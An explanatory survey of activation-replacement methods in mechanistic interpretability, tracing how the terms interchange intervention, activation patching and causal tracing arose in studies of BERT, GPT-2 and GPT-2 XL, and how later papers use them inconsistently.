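# Interchange interventions, activation patching and causal tracing compared

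## Background: replacing an activation with one from another run

In interchange intervention, activation patching and causal tracing, a researcher runs a neural network on an input, overwrites part of its internal state midway, and observes the effect on the output. Researchers disagree on whether the three names mean the same thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says activation patching is "also termed" causal tracing or interchange interventions, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026) calls patching and tracing only "a closely related operation" to interchange intervention, and says they need not presuppose a full account of the algorithm inside the network.

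These experiments come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Activation replacement is a neutral term for all of them, and it also covers cases where the new value is an average, a zero or random noise.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Models split text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts run these experiments.

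The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers then revise. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers. The vectors can be pictured as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. An activation is any of these vectors, or any other number the network computes while it processes one input.

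Each layer adds to the vector it receives and leaves the earlier contributions in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at each position, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. At any one position, a layer updates the running total like this:

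new total = old total + A + M.

Here A is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and M is that of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head picks up information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the residual stream at another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

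Each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So overwriting the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 10 can affect only higher layers, and only at "Tower" and the words that follow it.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then normalises the scores into probabilities.

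### One replacement, step by step

A competent model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first chooses a site, the place in the network whose activation will change. It could be one attention head, one MLP, or the residual stream at one layer and one token. In this example, the site is the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the landmark's name.

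1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at the site. This prompt is the source input.
2. Run the network on "The Colosseum is in", the base input, and let it compute as usual up to the site.
3. Overwrite the activation there with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the network continue. Later activations that depend on the site now come out differently, though nobody has touched them directly.
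5. Read the output and compare it with an ordinary run on the base input.

For example, Lincroft and colleagues moved the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the completion changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector they moved was not yet a finished answer, because decoding it directly into words ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

Each replacement tests only one site, so researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions or heads and plot the results as a map. The two prompts also have to line up so that each site in one run has a counterpart in the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) therefore swaps in phrases with the same number of tokens.

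Replacing an activation cannot reveal where a model processes information that the two inputs share, because the saved activation carries the same information on that point as the one it overwrites. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by varying the source. With "The Colosseum is in" as the base, a source about the Louvre identifies the places that handle the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead identifies the places that carry the language of the prompt, and may not affect factual recall.

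### Putting a number on the effect

Let Y(x) stand for the output on input x, boiled down to one number, and M(x) for the activation at site M on that input. Then

Y(x, M(x'))

is the output when the network runs on x while the researcher holds M at the value it has on x'. The first slot is the base and the second is the source. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write patching experiments in this way, taking the notation from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect runs through some intermediate step.

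If the source and base are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x). If M is the whole residual stream at some layer, across all positions, then Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x'), because the later layers receive only activations computed from x'. Most sites of interest are smaller, and the result usually falls between Y(x) and Y(x').

The number Y is often a logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. For the landmark prompts, it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome", a difference of 0 makes them equally probable, and a negative difference makes "Rome" more probable. Subtracting also cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally.

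Here are some invented values, with E for the Eiffel Tower prompt and C for the Colosseum prompt.

| Run | Notation | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, unaltered | Y(E) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Colosseum, unaltered | Y(C) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Colosseum, site taken from Eiffel Tower | Y(C, M(E)) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Eiffel Tower, site taken from Colosseum | Y(E, M(C)) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

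The total effect is the change in Y when the whole input changes, which is Y(E) − Y(C) = 4 − (−2) = 6. The indirect effect through M is the change in Y when the input stays the same and only the site changes, which is Y(C, M(E)) − Y(C) = 1 − (−2) = 3. Zhang and Nanda divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives 0.5 here. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full difference. This patch restored half because the residual stream still carries the other components' contributions past the site, and those come from the Colosseum prompt.

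One can compute the same quantities with a different Y. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), where the name causal tracing comes from, uses the probability of the correct answer as Y.

Pearl (2013) defined the indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, before researchers applied the idea to neural networks. His example is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. No trial can do this directly, because finding out that amount means treating the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting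 Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observed that a language model does not pose this problem, because a researcher can run the same input under any intervention, as many times as needed.

### Clean and corrupted, base and source

Much of the literature on circuits, the small sets of components behind particular behaviours, uses the terms "clean" and "corrupted" for inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is a variant that does not. If the behaviour is answering "Paris", the Eiffel Tower prompt is clean and the Colosseum prompt is corrupted, even though the latter is a normal sentence with its own correct answer. In the original causal tracing, by contrast, the corrupted input is the clean prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name.

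A researcher can then patch in either direction.

| Direction | Base (run and overwritten) | Source (supplies the activation) | What the researcher looks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Sites that restore the behaviour | Y(C, M(E)) − Y(C) = 3 |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Sites that break the behaviour | Y(E) − Y(E, M(C)) = 2 |

The two figures concern the same site and the same pair of prompts, and they differ. Nothing in the definitions makes them agree.

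"Indirect effect" can refer to the result of either denoising or noising, so its meaning may differ between papers. Under Pearl's definition, the input stays at its reference value while the intermediate step changes. Denoising therefore gives the indirect effect of changing the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt, and noising gives the indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow another convention, which they trace to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. They call the denoising result the "pure indirect effect" and reserve "natural indirect effect" for the noising result.

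The terms "base" and "source" come from causal abstraction, the line of research that introduced interchange interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base the "destination", and Lincroft and colleagues call it the "target". The terms base and source don't imply that one input is good and the other corrupted. For example, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, a software library for such interventions, use "The capital of Spain is" as a base and "The capital of Italy is" as a source, and neither prompt is a corrupted version of the other.

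Much of the evidence on patching comes from a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should answer "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

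### High-level causal models

All the effects above measure how much the output changes. In work on causal abstraction, researchers start with a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and use it to predict the output after the replacement.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third. Written out as an algorithm with named variables, that is

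S = x + y, w = z, output = S + w.

On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. This small algorithm is a high-level causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each may take, and a mechanism for each variable that determines its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. "High-level" means that the variables are quantities a person can name, such as a partial sum, whereas the network has only large numbers of activations.

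The swap from the landmark example works on the algorithm too. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the swap sets S to its source value, 4 + 5 = 9. The third number still comes from the base, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

A second algorithm could add y and z first and then add x. Ordinary inputs can't distinguish it from the first, since both always return the correct sum. But their intermediate variables differ, so some swaps give different results. With the inputs just given, the second algorithm takes 5 + 6 = 11 from the source and adds the base's 1, which also gives 12. If the source is (4, 5, 9) instead, the first algorithm still gives 12 and the second gives 15.

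A neural network also fits this definition of a causal model, with activations as its variables and the trained weights determining its mechanisms. An alignment specifies which site in the network corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. For instance, someone might propose that a certain vector in a middle layer corresponds to S. If so, swapping that vector should have the same effect on the output as swapping the value of S in the algorithm. If the algorithm outputs 12 after the swap, then 12 is the predicted output for the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the predicted output.

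## The experiments that introduced the three terms

### Interchange intervention: a rule about negation in BERT

The first interchange interventions tested an even smaller algorithm than the sum of three numbers. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second. Anyone who is dancing is moving, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses this, so "not move" entails "not dance". Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that labels such cases correctly also follows that rule internally.

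MoNLI, a dataset written for the experiment, has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ by one noun. For example, the correct label for "The three children are not holding plants" followed by "The three children are not holding flowers" is "entailment", because flowers are plants. Reversing the order changes the label to "neutral", because children who are not holding flowers might be holding another plant. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels.

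The network was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Unlike the GPT models, BERT lets every position draw on all the others, including later ones. After training on SNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, BERT correctly labelled 94.4% of the MoNLI pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. It evidently treated negated sentences as if the "not" were absent. Further training on some of the negated pairs raised its accuracy on the others to 90.0%, even though the two groups shared no swapped nouns.

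That looks like a general rule, but the authors called the evidence weak, because solving such a task does not guarantee any particular structure inside the network. They wrote the rule out as an algorithm, INFER:

1. Determine how the two nouns relate and store the result in a variable, lexrel. It has two possible values: the first noun is either the narrower term (flowers, then plants) or the broader one (plants, then flowers).
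2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of lexrel. Otherwise return lexrel itself.

A final value of "narrower first" means entailment, and "broader first" means neutral. Lexrel is the only intermediate variable, so the experiment tested whether some vector in BERT plays the same role.

The search covered only 36 vectors, one for each of three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers. The tokens were the swapped noun in the first sentence, the swapped noun in the second, and a marker at the front of every input. The first step used probes, small classifiers that learn to read a piece of information off an activation. Probes recovered lexrel at 34 of the 36 locations, so probing could not determine which copy BERT used for its answer, or whether it used any of them.

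The experiments overwrote a value computed for one input, the base, with the value computed for another, the source. For example, a base that contains "not" and whose nouns go from "trees" to "elms" has the label "entailment". A source whose nouns go from "pugs" to "dogs" has the opposite value of lexrel, so overwriting lexrel in INFER with the source's value changes the output to "neutral". If a vector in BERT stores lexrel, and BERT uses it, then overwriting that vector with the one from the source should also change BERT's answer to "neutral". A source with the same value of lexrel as the base should not change the answer.

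Write INFER(i, lexrel(j)) for the algorithm's output on base i when lexrel takes its value from source j, and BERT(i, L(j)) for the network's output when the vector at location L does. The condition is

INFER(i, lexrel(j)) = BERT(i, L(j)) for all i and j in a set S of examples.

With 2,678 examples, checking every combination of base and source takes about 7 million swaps at a single location. Checking all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million, more than the researchers could run. Instead, they ran a random sample of swaps at each location to find the most promising one. They chose the vector of the second sentence's noun in layer 3 and ran all 7 million swaps there.

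Each example can be represented as a dot, with a line between two dots if the condition holds for that pair. The most promising location was the one where these lines clustered most. If every two dots in a group are connected, BERT behaves like INFER under every swap among those examples. Finding the largest such group is computationally intractable at this scale, so the authors used a greedy procedure that kept discarding poorly connected examples until a fully connected group remained. They also required both values of lexrel to occur in the group. Otherwise INFER would never predict a change of label, and a vector with no influence on the output would pass.

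The procedure found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, a total of 245, or about 9% of the dataset. A group counted only if every swap within it came out as predicted. The paper does not use interchange intervention accuracy, a measure that would have given credit for partial success.

If swapping vectors had made BERT answer at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This calculation accounts for the search because it covers every possible group, but random answering is a weak alternative to rule out. The largest group also contains only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns in the dataset. The paper interprets this as a sign that the group reflects a coherent area of meaning. One would also expect this if the vector carried something more specific than lexrel that happens to coincide with it for those words.

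They concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of entailment and negation, but they did not take the other 91% as evidence that BERT departs from INFER on larger sets. They had exhaustively tested only one location, and BERT might keep lexrel in different places for different inputs. The variable might occupy only a few of a vector's numbers, which would make the whole vector too coarse a unit. A greedy search can also miss larger groups.

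The authors also called the method "not yet formally grounded". Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* dates the theory to 2021 and 2022 and calls the BERT experiment "an early version of causal abstraction analysis".

### Causal mediation analysis: gender bias in GPT-2

Geiger and colleagues discuss earlier intervention studies, including one by Vig and colleagues, also from 2020. Both groups objected that probes find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. But Vig and colleagues, who had no algorithm to test, wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry the effect of gendered words on its predictions, and whether those parts are few or many.

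In one experiment, researchers gave a language model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced "nurse" with "man".

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The ratio in the last column is their Y. They defined effects as proportional changes in Y, because the raw ratios vary enormously from prompt to prompt. The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a part M of the network, the indirect and direct effects are

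indirect effect = Y(nurse, M(man)) / Y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = Y(man, M(nurse)) / Y(nurse) − 1.

The opposite swap measures the direct effect. It changes the input to "man" but keeps M at its value for "nurse", so any change in the output must come through paths other than M.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, for a total of 2,873 prompts. For professions that people associate with men, such as "doctor", the replacement word was "woman". The researchers overwrote neurons at the position of the profession, first one at a time and then in groups.

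The attention-head experiments required sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the possible continuations "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, and "was screaming", which makes her the farmer. The source prompt has "he" instead of "she". The experiments copied each head's attention weights, but not its output, from the source run to the other run. These weights determine how much the head draws from each earlier word.

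In GPT-2 small, the effects came from a small part of the network. Replacing the weights of 10 selected heads had as much effect as replacing those of all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Replacing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Most of the other neurons had little effect, and many had an effect in the opposite direction. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, the effects were not concentrated in a few heads, so training had produced that concentration.

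In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of individual neurons sum to 4.0, while replacing all neurons together has an effect of 112.3. This joint effect must equal the average total effect, because replacing everything at the profession's position amounts to changing the word. A map of individual neurons' effects therefore misses nearly all of their combined effect. For heads, by contrast, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect across the GPT-2 models.

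The paper comes closest to describing a mechanism when it examines what the three strongest heads attend to. In the nurse and farmer sentence, one head attends from the pronoun to the person whom the stereotype suggests, another attends to the words just after that person, and the third attends to the other person. The authors did not use these observations to predict what GPT-2 should output after a given swap, so no indirect effect, large or small, could have counted as a failed test.

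Like GPT-2, two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, had a few heads with large effects. Results for BERT and its relatives were mixed and depended on the method used to score continuations of several words, since such models have no single obvious method for this.

### Causal tracing: facts in GPT-2 XL

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea of an indirect effect from Pearl and from Vig and colleagues and applied it to facts. Their paper was first titled *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, and they later changed "Knowledge" to "Associations". A GPT model completes "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" with "soccer". They wanted to know where in the network the model retrieves that fact, partly to make it possible to correct a wrong fact by changing a few weights.

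The first version of the paper opens with an experiment in which copying a single vector from the Rapinoe sentence into a run about Shaquille O'Neal changed the predicted sport from basketball to soccer. This is the same kind of experiment as the one with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and it involves no noise. That version allows two ways to corrupt the input, using a different subject or adding random noise. The main results come from noise, and people usually mean the noise procedure when they refer to causal tracing.

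It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its hidden states, the residual stream vectors at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, the vectors with which the network starts. For "Megan Rapinoe" that means every token of the name. The network can no longer tell who the sentence is about, and the probability of "soccer" drops.
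3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays in place, but the researcher resets one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

Let x be the prompt, x* the same prompt with noise, h the chosen hidden state and Y the probability of the correct answer. The total effect is Y(x) − Y(x*), and the indirect effect is Y(x*, h(x)) − Y(x*).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a heatmap of indirect effects. This kind of patching, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, is called denoising. Researchers disagree about whether a network processing noise is a fair baseline for the comparison.

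Meng and colleagues ran this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, with 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they sampled it ten times for each prompt. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

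Hidden states had large indirect effects in two areas of the heatmap. The first was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, just before the network gives its answer. This is expected, because restoring the final state at the final token restores the whole prediction. The second was in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, well before the network outputs "soccer". The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, so restoring a single hidden state reversed almost half of the noise's effect.

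*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. Restoring a single layer of either did almost nothing, so the experiment restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the average indirect effect was 6.6 percentage points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, later guessed that such wide windows were needed because the experiment measured probability. A patch that recovers half of a difference in log probability has a substantial effect, but the change in probability can be close to zero.

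Another experiment tested the role of the MLPs more directly. It restored a hidden state at the last subject token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had much less effect, while restoring one in higher layers had almost the same effect as before. The low-layer states therefore depend on later MLPs to make them useful for the prediction, and the higher-layer states already include the results of that processing.

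From this result, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also suggests that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, and tries to confirm this by editing facts into a single layer.

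This account is more detailed than Vig and colleagues', and the experiment with frozen MLPs could have contradicted it. Still, the authors arrived at the mechanism after seeing the traces. They described it in words, without a variable like lexrel that one could set to a new value to derive the network's next answer.

Several checks supported the general pattern. Also corrupting the token after the subject changed the results little. Noise that matched the spread of real embeddings more closely gave similar results, but with smaller effects. With noise a third as strong, the total effect was too small for the method to work. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX had heatmaps similar to GPT-2's, but attention played a larger part at the subject.

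Some prompts differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive states were at "Windows", the first word of the name. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" did not affect the model's answer about where the company is headquartered.

### How "activation patching" became the common name

None of these three experiments was called "activation patching", the name most circuits researchers now use. The term was in use by November 2022, when Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, listed it among their tools for studying indirect object identification. They used the term in passing while introducing their own technique, path patching, which they presented as a generalisation of the mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues.

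In path patching, the new value reaches only the components the researcher selects, not everything downstream. Wang and colleagues used it to find heads that influence the output without going through other heads. Their base was a normal sentence about Mary and John, and their source was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so it gave no clue to the right answer. Replacing a head's output along its direct path to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for only three heads, one in layer 10 and two in layer 9.

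Nanda tried to reconstruct the technique's history in a February 2023 post. The gender bias study was the earliest work Nanda knew of that resembled activation patching, but Nanda had first met the technique as "causal tracing" in the paper on facts. "I'm not entirely sure where the names activation patching vs causal tracing came from," Nanda wrote, adding that the two were more or less interchangeable, and then chose "activation patching". Nanda described the gender bias study in terms of clean and corrupted prompts, whereas Vig and colleagues had written of an intervention on the input and a mediator. The post also links to an explainer and demonstration code that use the name "activation patching", which probably helped the name spread.

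A related procedure became known at Redwood Research as resampling ablation. Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see what stops working. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this gave noisy results. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average output as a baseline. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Resampling replaces the activation with the component's activation on another actual input.

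Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a test of hypotheses. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if a head responds only to whether a name appears twice, its activation on one sentence with a repeated name should be interchangeable with its activation on any other such sentence. The researcher makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the network still performs as well. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

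Nanda called causal scrubbing "activation patching on steroids". Like the BERT experiment, it starts with a hypothesis and uses it to predict what should happen after a swap. But according to INFER, some swaps should change the label and others should not, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether behaviour stays the same after the replacement.

Nanda also tried to give each name its own meaning. In *how to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from the same post, causal tracing means putting clean activations into a corrupted run, resample ablation means putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and activation patching covers both. By this definition, causal tracing doesn't require noise, so the athlete swap qualifies. Nanda apologised for not following the scheme consistently in the post.

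The distinctions did not last long. Later in 2023, Zhang and Nanda described activation patching as "a standard technique" that is "also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention", and credited it to Vig and colleagues. By 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda were listing resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as further names for it. The original experiments had differed in these respects:

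| Experiment | Replacement value | Base | What the authors compared | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention, Geiger and colleagues (2020) | The same vector on another MoNLI example | Any MoNLI example | BERT's label after the swap, with INFER's label after the same swap | The vector acts like lexrel on groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples |
| Causal mediation analysis, Vig and colleagues (2020) | Neurons or attention weights from a prompt with one gendered word changed | The unchanged prompt | The ratio of two continuations, with and without the swap | A few heads and neurons carry most of the effect |
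| Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues (2022) | A hidden state from the clean prompt | The same prompt with noise on the subject | The probability of the correct answer, with and without the restored state | Middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token |

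## How research groups use the terms

Later authors name these procedures inconsistently, using the same name for different experiments in different papers and sometimes within a single paper.

### Lists of synonyms

Heimersheim and Nanda list five names for one technique. Zhang and Nanda give the same list, except that they have "representation denoising" in place of "resample ablation". Heimersheim and Nanda later use "resample ablation" to mean noising, which is the opposite of denoising, so a reader who combines the two lists would equate two opposite experiments.

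Zhang and Nanda always restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, so in their experiments "activation patching" means denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda advise readers in a footnote to avoid the name "causal tracing", because some authors use it specifically for the noise procedure and others use it for any patch of clean activations into a corrupted run. Their table of techniques lists the name twice, once for each meaning.

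Wu and colleagues, who wrote the pyvene library, treat only two of the three terms as synonyms. They introduce interchange interventions as "also known as activation patching" and discuss causal tracing separately, under interventions that add something to an activation. To reproduce the causal tracing heatmaps of Meng and colleagues, they add noise and also replace activations with those from the same sentence without the noise.

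Some recent work, such as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, still lists the terms as synonyms. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, has no such list but similarly groups earlier work under one term. It cites Vig and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, the BERT experiment and Wang and colleagues together as sources for "activation patching".

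### Activation patching as a family of methods

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, calls activation patching "a collective term" that covers causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and causal ablation. The replacement activation may be zero, an average, random noise or an activation from another run. Activation patching in this sense is about as broad as the umbrella term "activation replacement". But the "standard protocol" that Bereska and Gavves then describe uses two prompts and only patches clean activations into a corrupted run. As a definition, it would exclude several of the methods listed above.

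Other authors use "activation patching" more narrowly. Lincroft and colleagues use it for setting an activation to the value it would have under a different input, which excludes replacing it with zero or an average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe activation patching as a way of estimating the natural indirect effect. In their convention, noising estimates this effect, so Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments estimate something else.

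In image research, "patch" also means a small piece of an image. *Inference Dynamics*, a paper about image classifiers, describes Causal Attribution via Activation Patching, a method that inserts the internal representations of image patches into a neutral visual context to estimate how much each patch contributes.

### Causal tracing as a direction

In 2023, Nanda classified causal tracing as denoising and resample ablation as noising. Nanda also counted zeros, averages and noise as possible corrupted activations, so ordinary ablation is also noising.

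Bereska and Gavves use the same vocabulary for the two directions, but earlier in their review they list causal tracing as one technique within the family, citing Meng and colleagues, so the name has two meanings. The review is also inconsistent about what each direction reveals. According to the main text, patching clean activations into a corrupted run identifies sufficient components and the reverse identifies necessary ones, but a figure caption swaps the two. The main text agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda, but they make a similar slip in an example about redundant components, where they summarize a noising experiment with the sentence "Denoising found only one of the circuit components."

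The direction of patching also depends on which prompt the author calls clean. Zhang and Nanda call the Eiffel Tower prompt clean and the Colosseum prompt corrupted, while Bereska and Gavves's illustration reverses these labels. Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run is therefore causal tracing under Bereska and Gavves's labels and resample ablation under Zhang and Nanda's, though the network performs the same computation.

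"Resample ablation" has a second meaning. In causal scrubbing, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, the term refers to swaps in which the source and the base agree on a variable in the hypothesis. So authors who use the term may have chosen the source either to disrupt the behaviour or to preserve it.

### A proposal to merge two of the terms

In a preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" synonymously, but they changed this advice in the journal version of May 2025. In both versions, they note that an activation patch is typically equivalent to an interchange intervention, but that some authors use "activation patch" for other things. In their reading, Wang and colleagues mean interchange interventions, while Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, also include ablations. They found the broadest usage in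 work on Patchscopes, a 2024 framework that also allows arbitrary transformations of an activation.

The journal version drops this proposal and retitles the section "Patching Activations with Interchange Interventions". It now warns that inconsistent terminology can confuse readers about which technique a paper used. It proposes "activation patch" as the broad term for interventions on a neural network's hidden vectors, and reserves "interchange intervention" for the operation of fixing some variables in a causal model at the values they would have on other inputs.

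Under the new definitions, neither term is a special case of the other. Setting a hidden vector to zero is an activation patch but not an interchange intervention. Swapping the partial sum S in the algorithm that adds three numbers is an interchange intervention but not an activation patch, because the algorithm has no hidden vectors.

The revision still places causal tracing in two categories. Like the earlier version, it cites Meng and colleagues under causal mediation analysis, alongside Vig and colleagues, but also lists causal tracing under ablation, where it describes the method as adding random noise to activations. Each category fits one part of the procedure, and the ablation entry leaves out the restoration step.

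The definition of "indirect effect" also changed between the two versions. The preprint's definition corresponds to noising, and the journal version's corresponds to denoising. With the invented landmark numbers, the indirect effect is 2 under the preprint's definition and 3 under the journal's.

### Interchange interventions as a separate category

Several papers from 2026 reserve "interchange intervention" for work with a high-level model. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, which examines how language models handle code with conflicting cues about its meaning, associates interchange interventions with frameworks that relate a network's computations to abstract explanations. It describes causal tracing and activation patching as tools for localization. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which covers the statistical evaluation of such experiments, groups activation patching, path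 patching and causal tracing under claims that some component, path or circuit supports a behaviour. Researchers measure the effect of intervening on that part, and "the explanation is not a separate high-level model". *Inference Dynamics* makes nearly the same distinction.

The 2026 papers group activation patching with causal tracing, whereas Wu and colleagues group it with interchange interventions. Both groupings make sense. Wu and colleagues classify experiments by what the researcher does to the network, so causal tracing is separate because it adds noise. The 2026 papers classify them by what the researcher claims, so interchange interventions are separate because their claims involve a high-level model.

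| Authors or work | Year | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 2023 | Causal tracing | Any patch of clean activations into a corrupted run |
| Zhang and Nanda | 2023 | Activation patching | One of five names; in the experiments, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | 2024 | Causal tracing | One of five names, but a footnote advises against using it |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Interchange intervention | The same as activation patching; causal tracing is separate |
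| Bereska and Gavves | 2024 | Activation patching | A family that includes zeros, averages, noise and activations from other runs |
| Geiger and colleagues | 2025 | Activation patch | Any intervention on hidden vectors; in the preprint, a synonym of interchange intervention |
| *When Models Decide and When They Bind* | 2026 | Activation patching | Putting activations from a clean prompt into a run on a modified prompt |
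| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 2026 | Activation patching | A way of estimating the natural indirect effect |
| *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | 2026 | Activation patching, causal tracing | Measuring a component's effect, with no separate high-level model |
| *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* | 2026 | Interchange intervention | Part of a framework for relating a network to an abstract explanation |
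| *Agentic Large Language Models* | 2026 | Interchange intervention | The same as activation patching and causal tracing |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 2026 | Activation patching | Setting an activation to its value under a different input |

### Mistaking noise for a natural prompt

Loose terminology can mislead readers about what an experiment did. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, activation patching "requires two prompts", a clean one and a modified version of it. This is true of the paper's own experiments, which swap either the symbol or the content of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. But the same passage cites Meng and colleagues for the technique, so a reader could easily conclude that they located facts by comparing sentences about two different subjects. Their main results came from adding noise to the embeddings of the subject in a single prompt.

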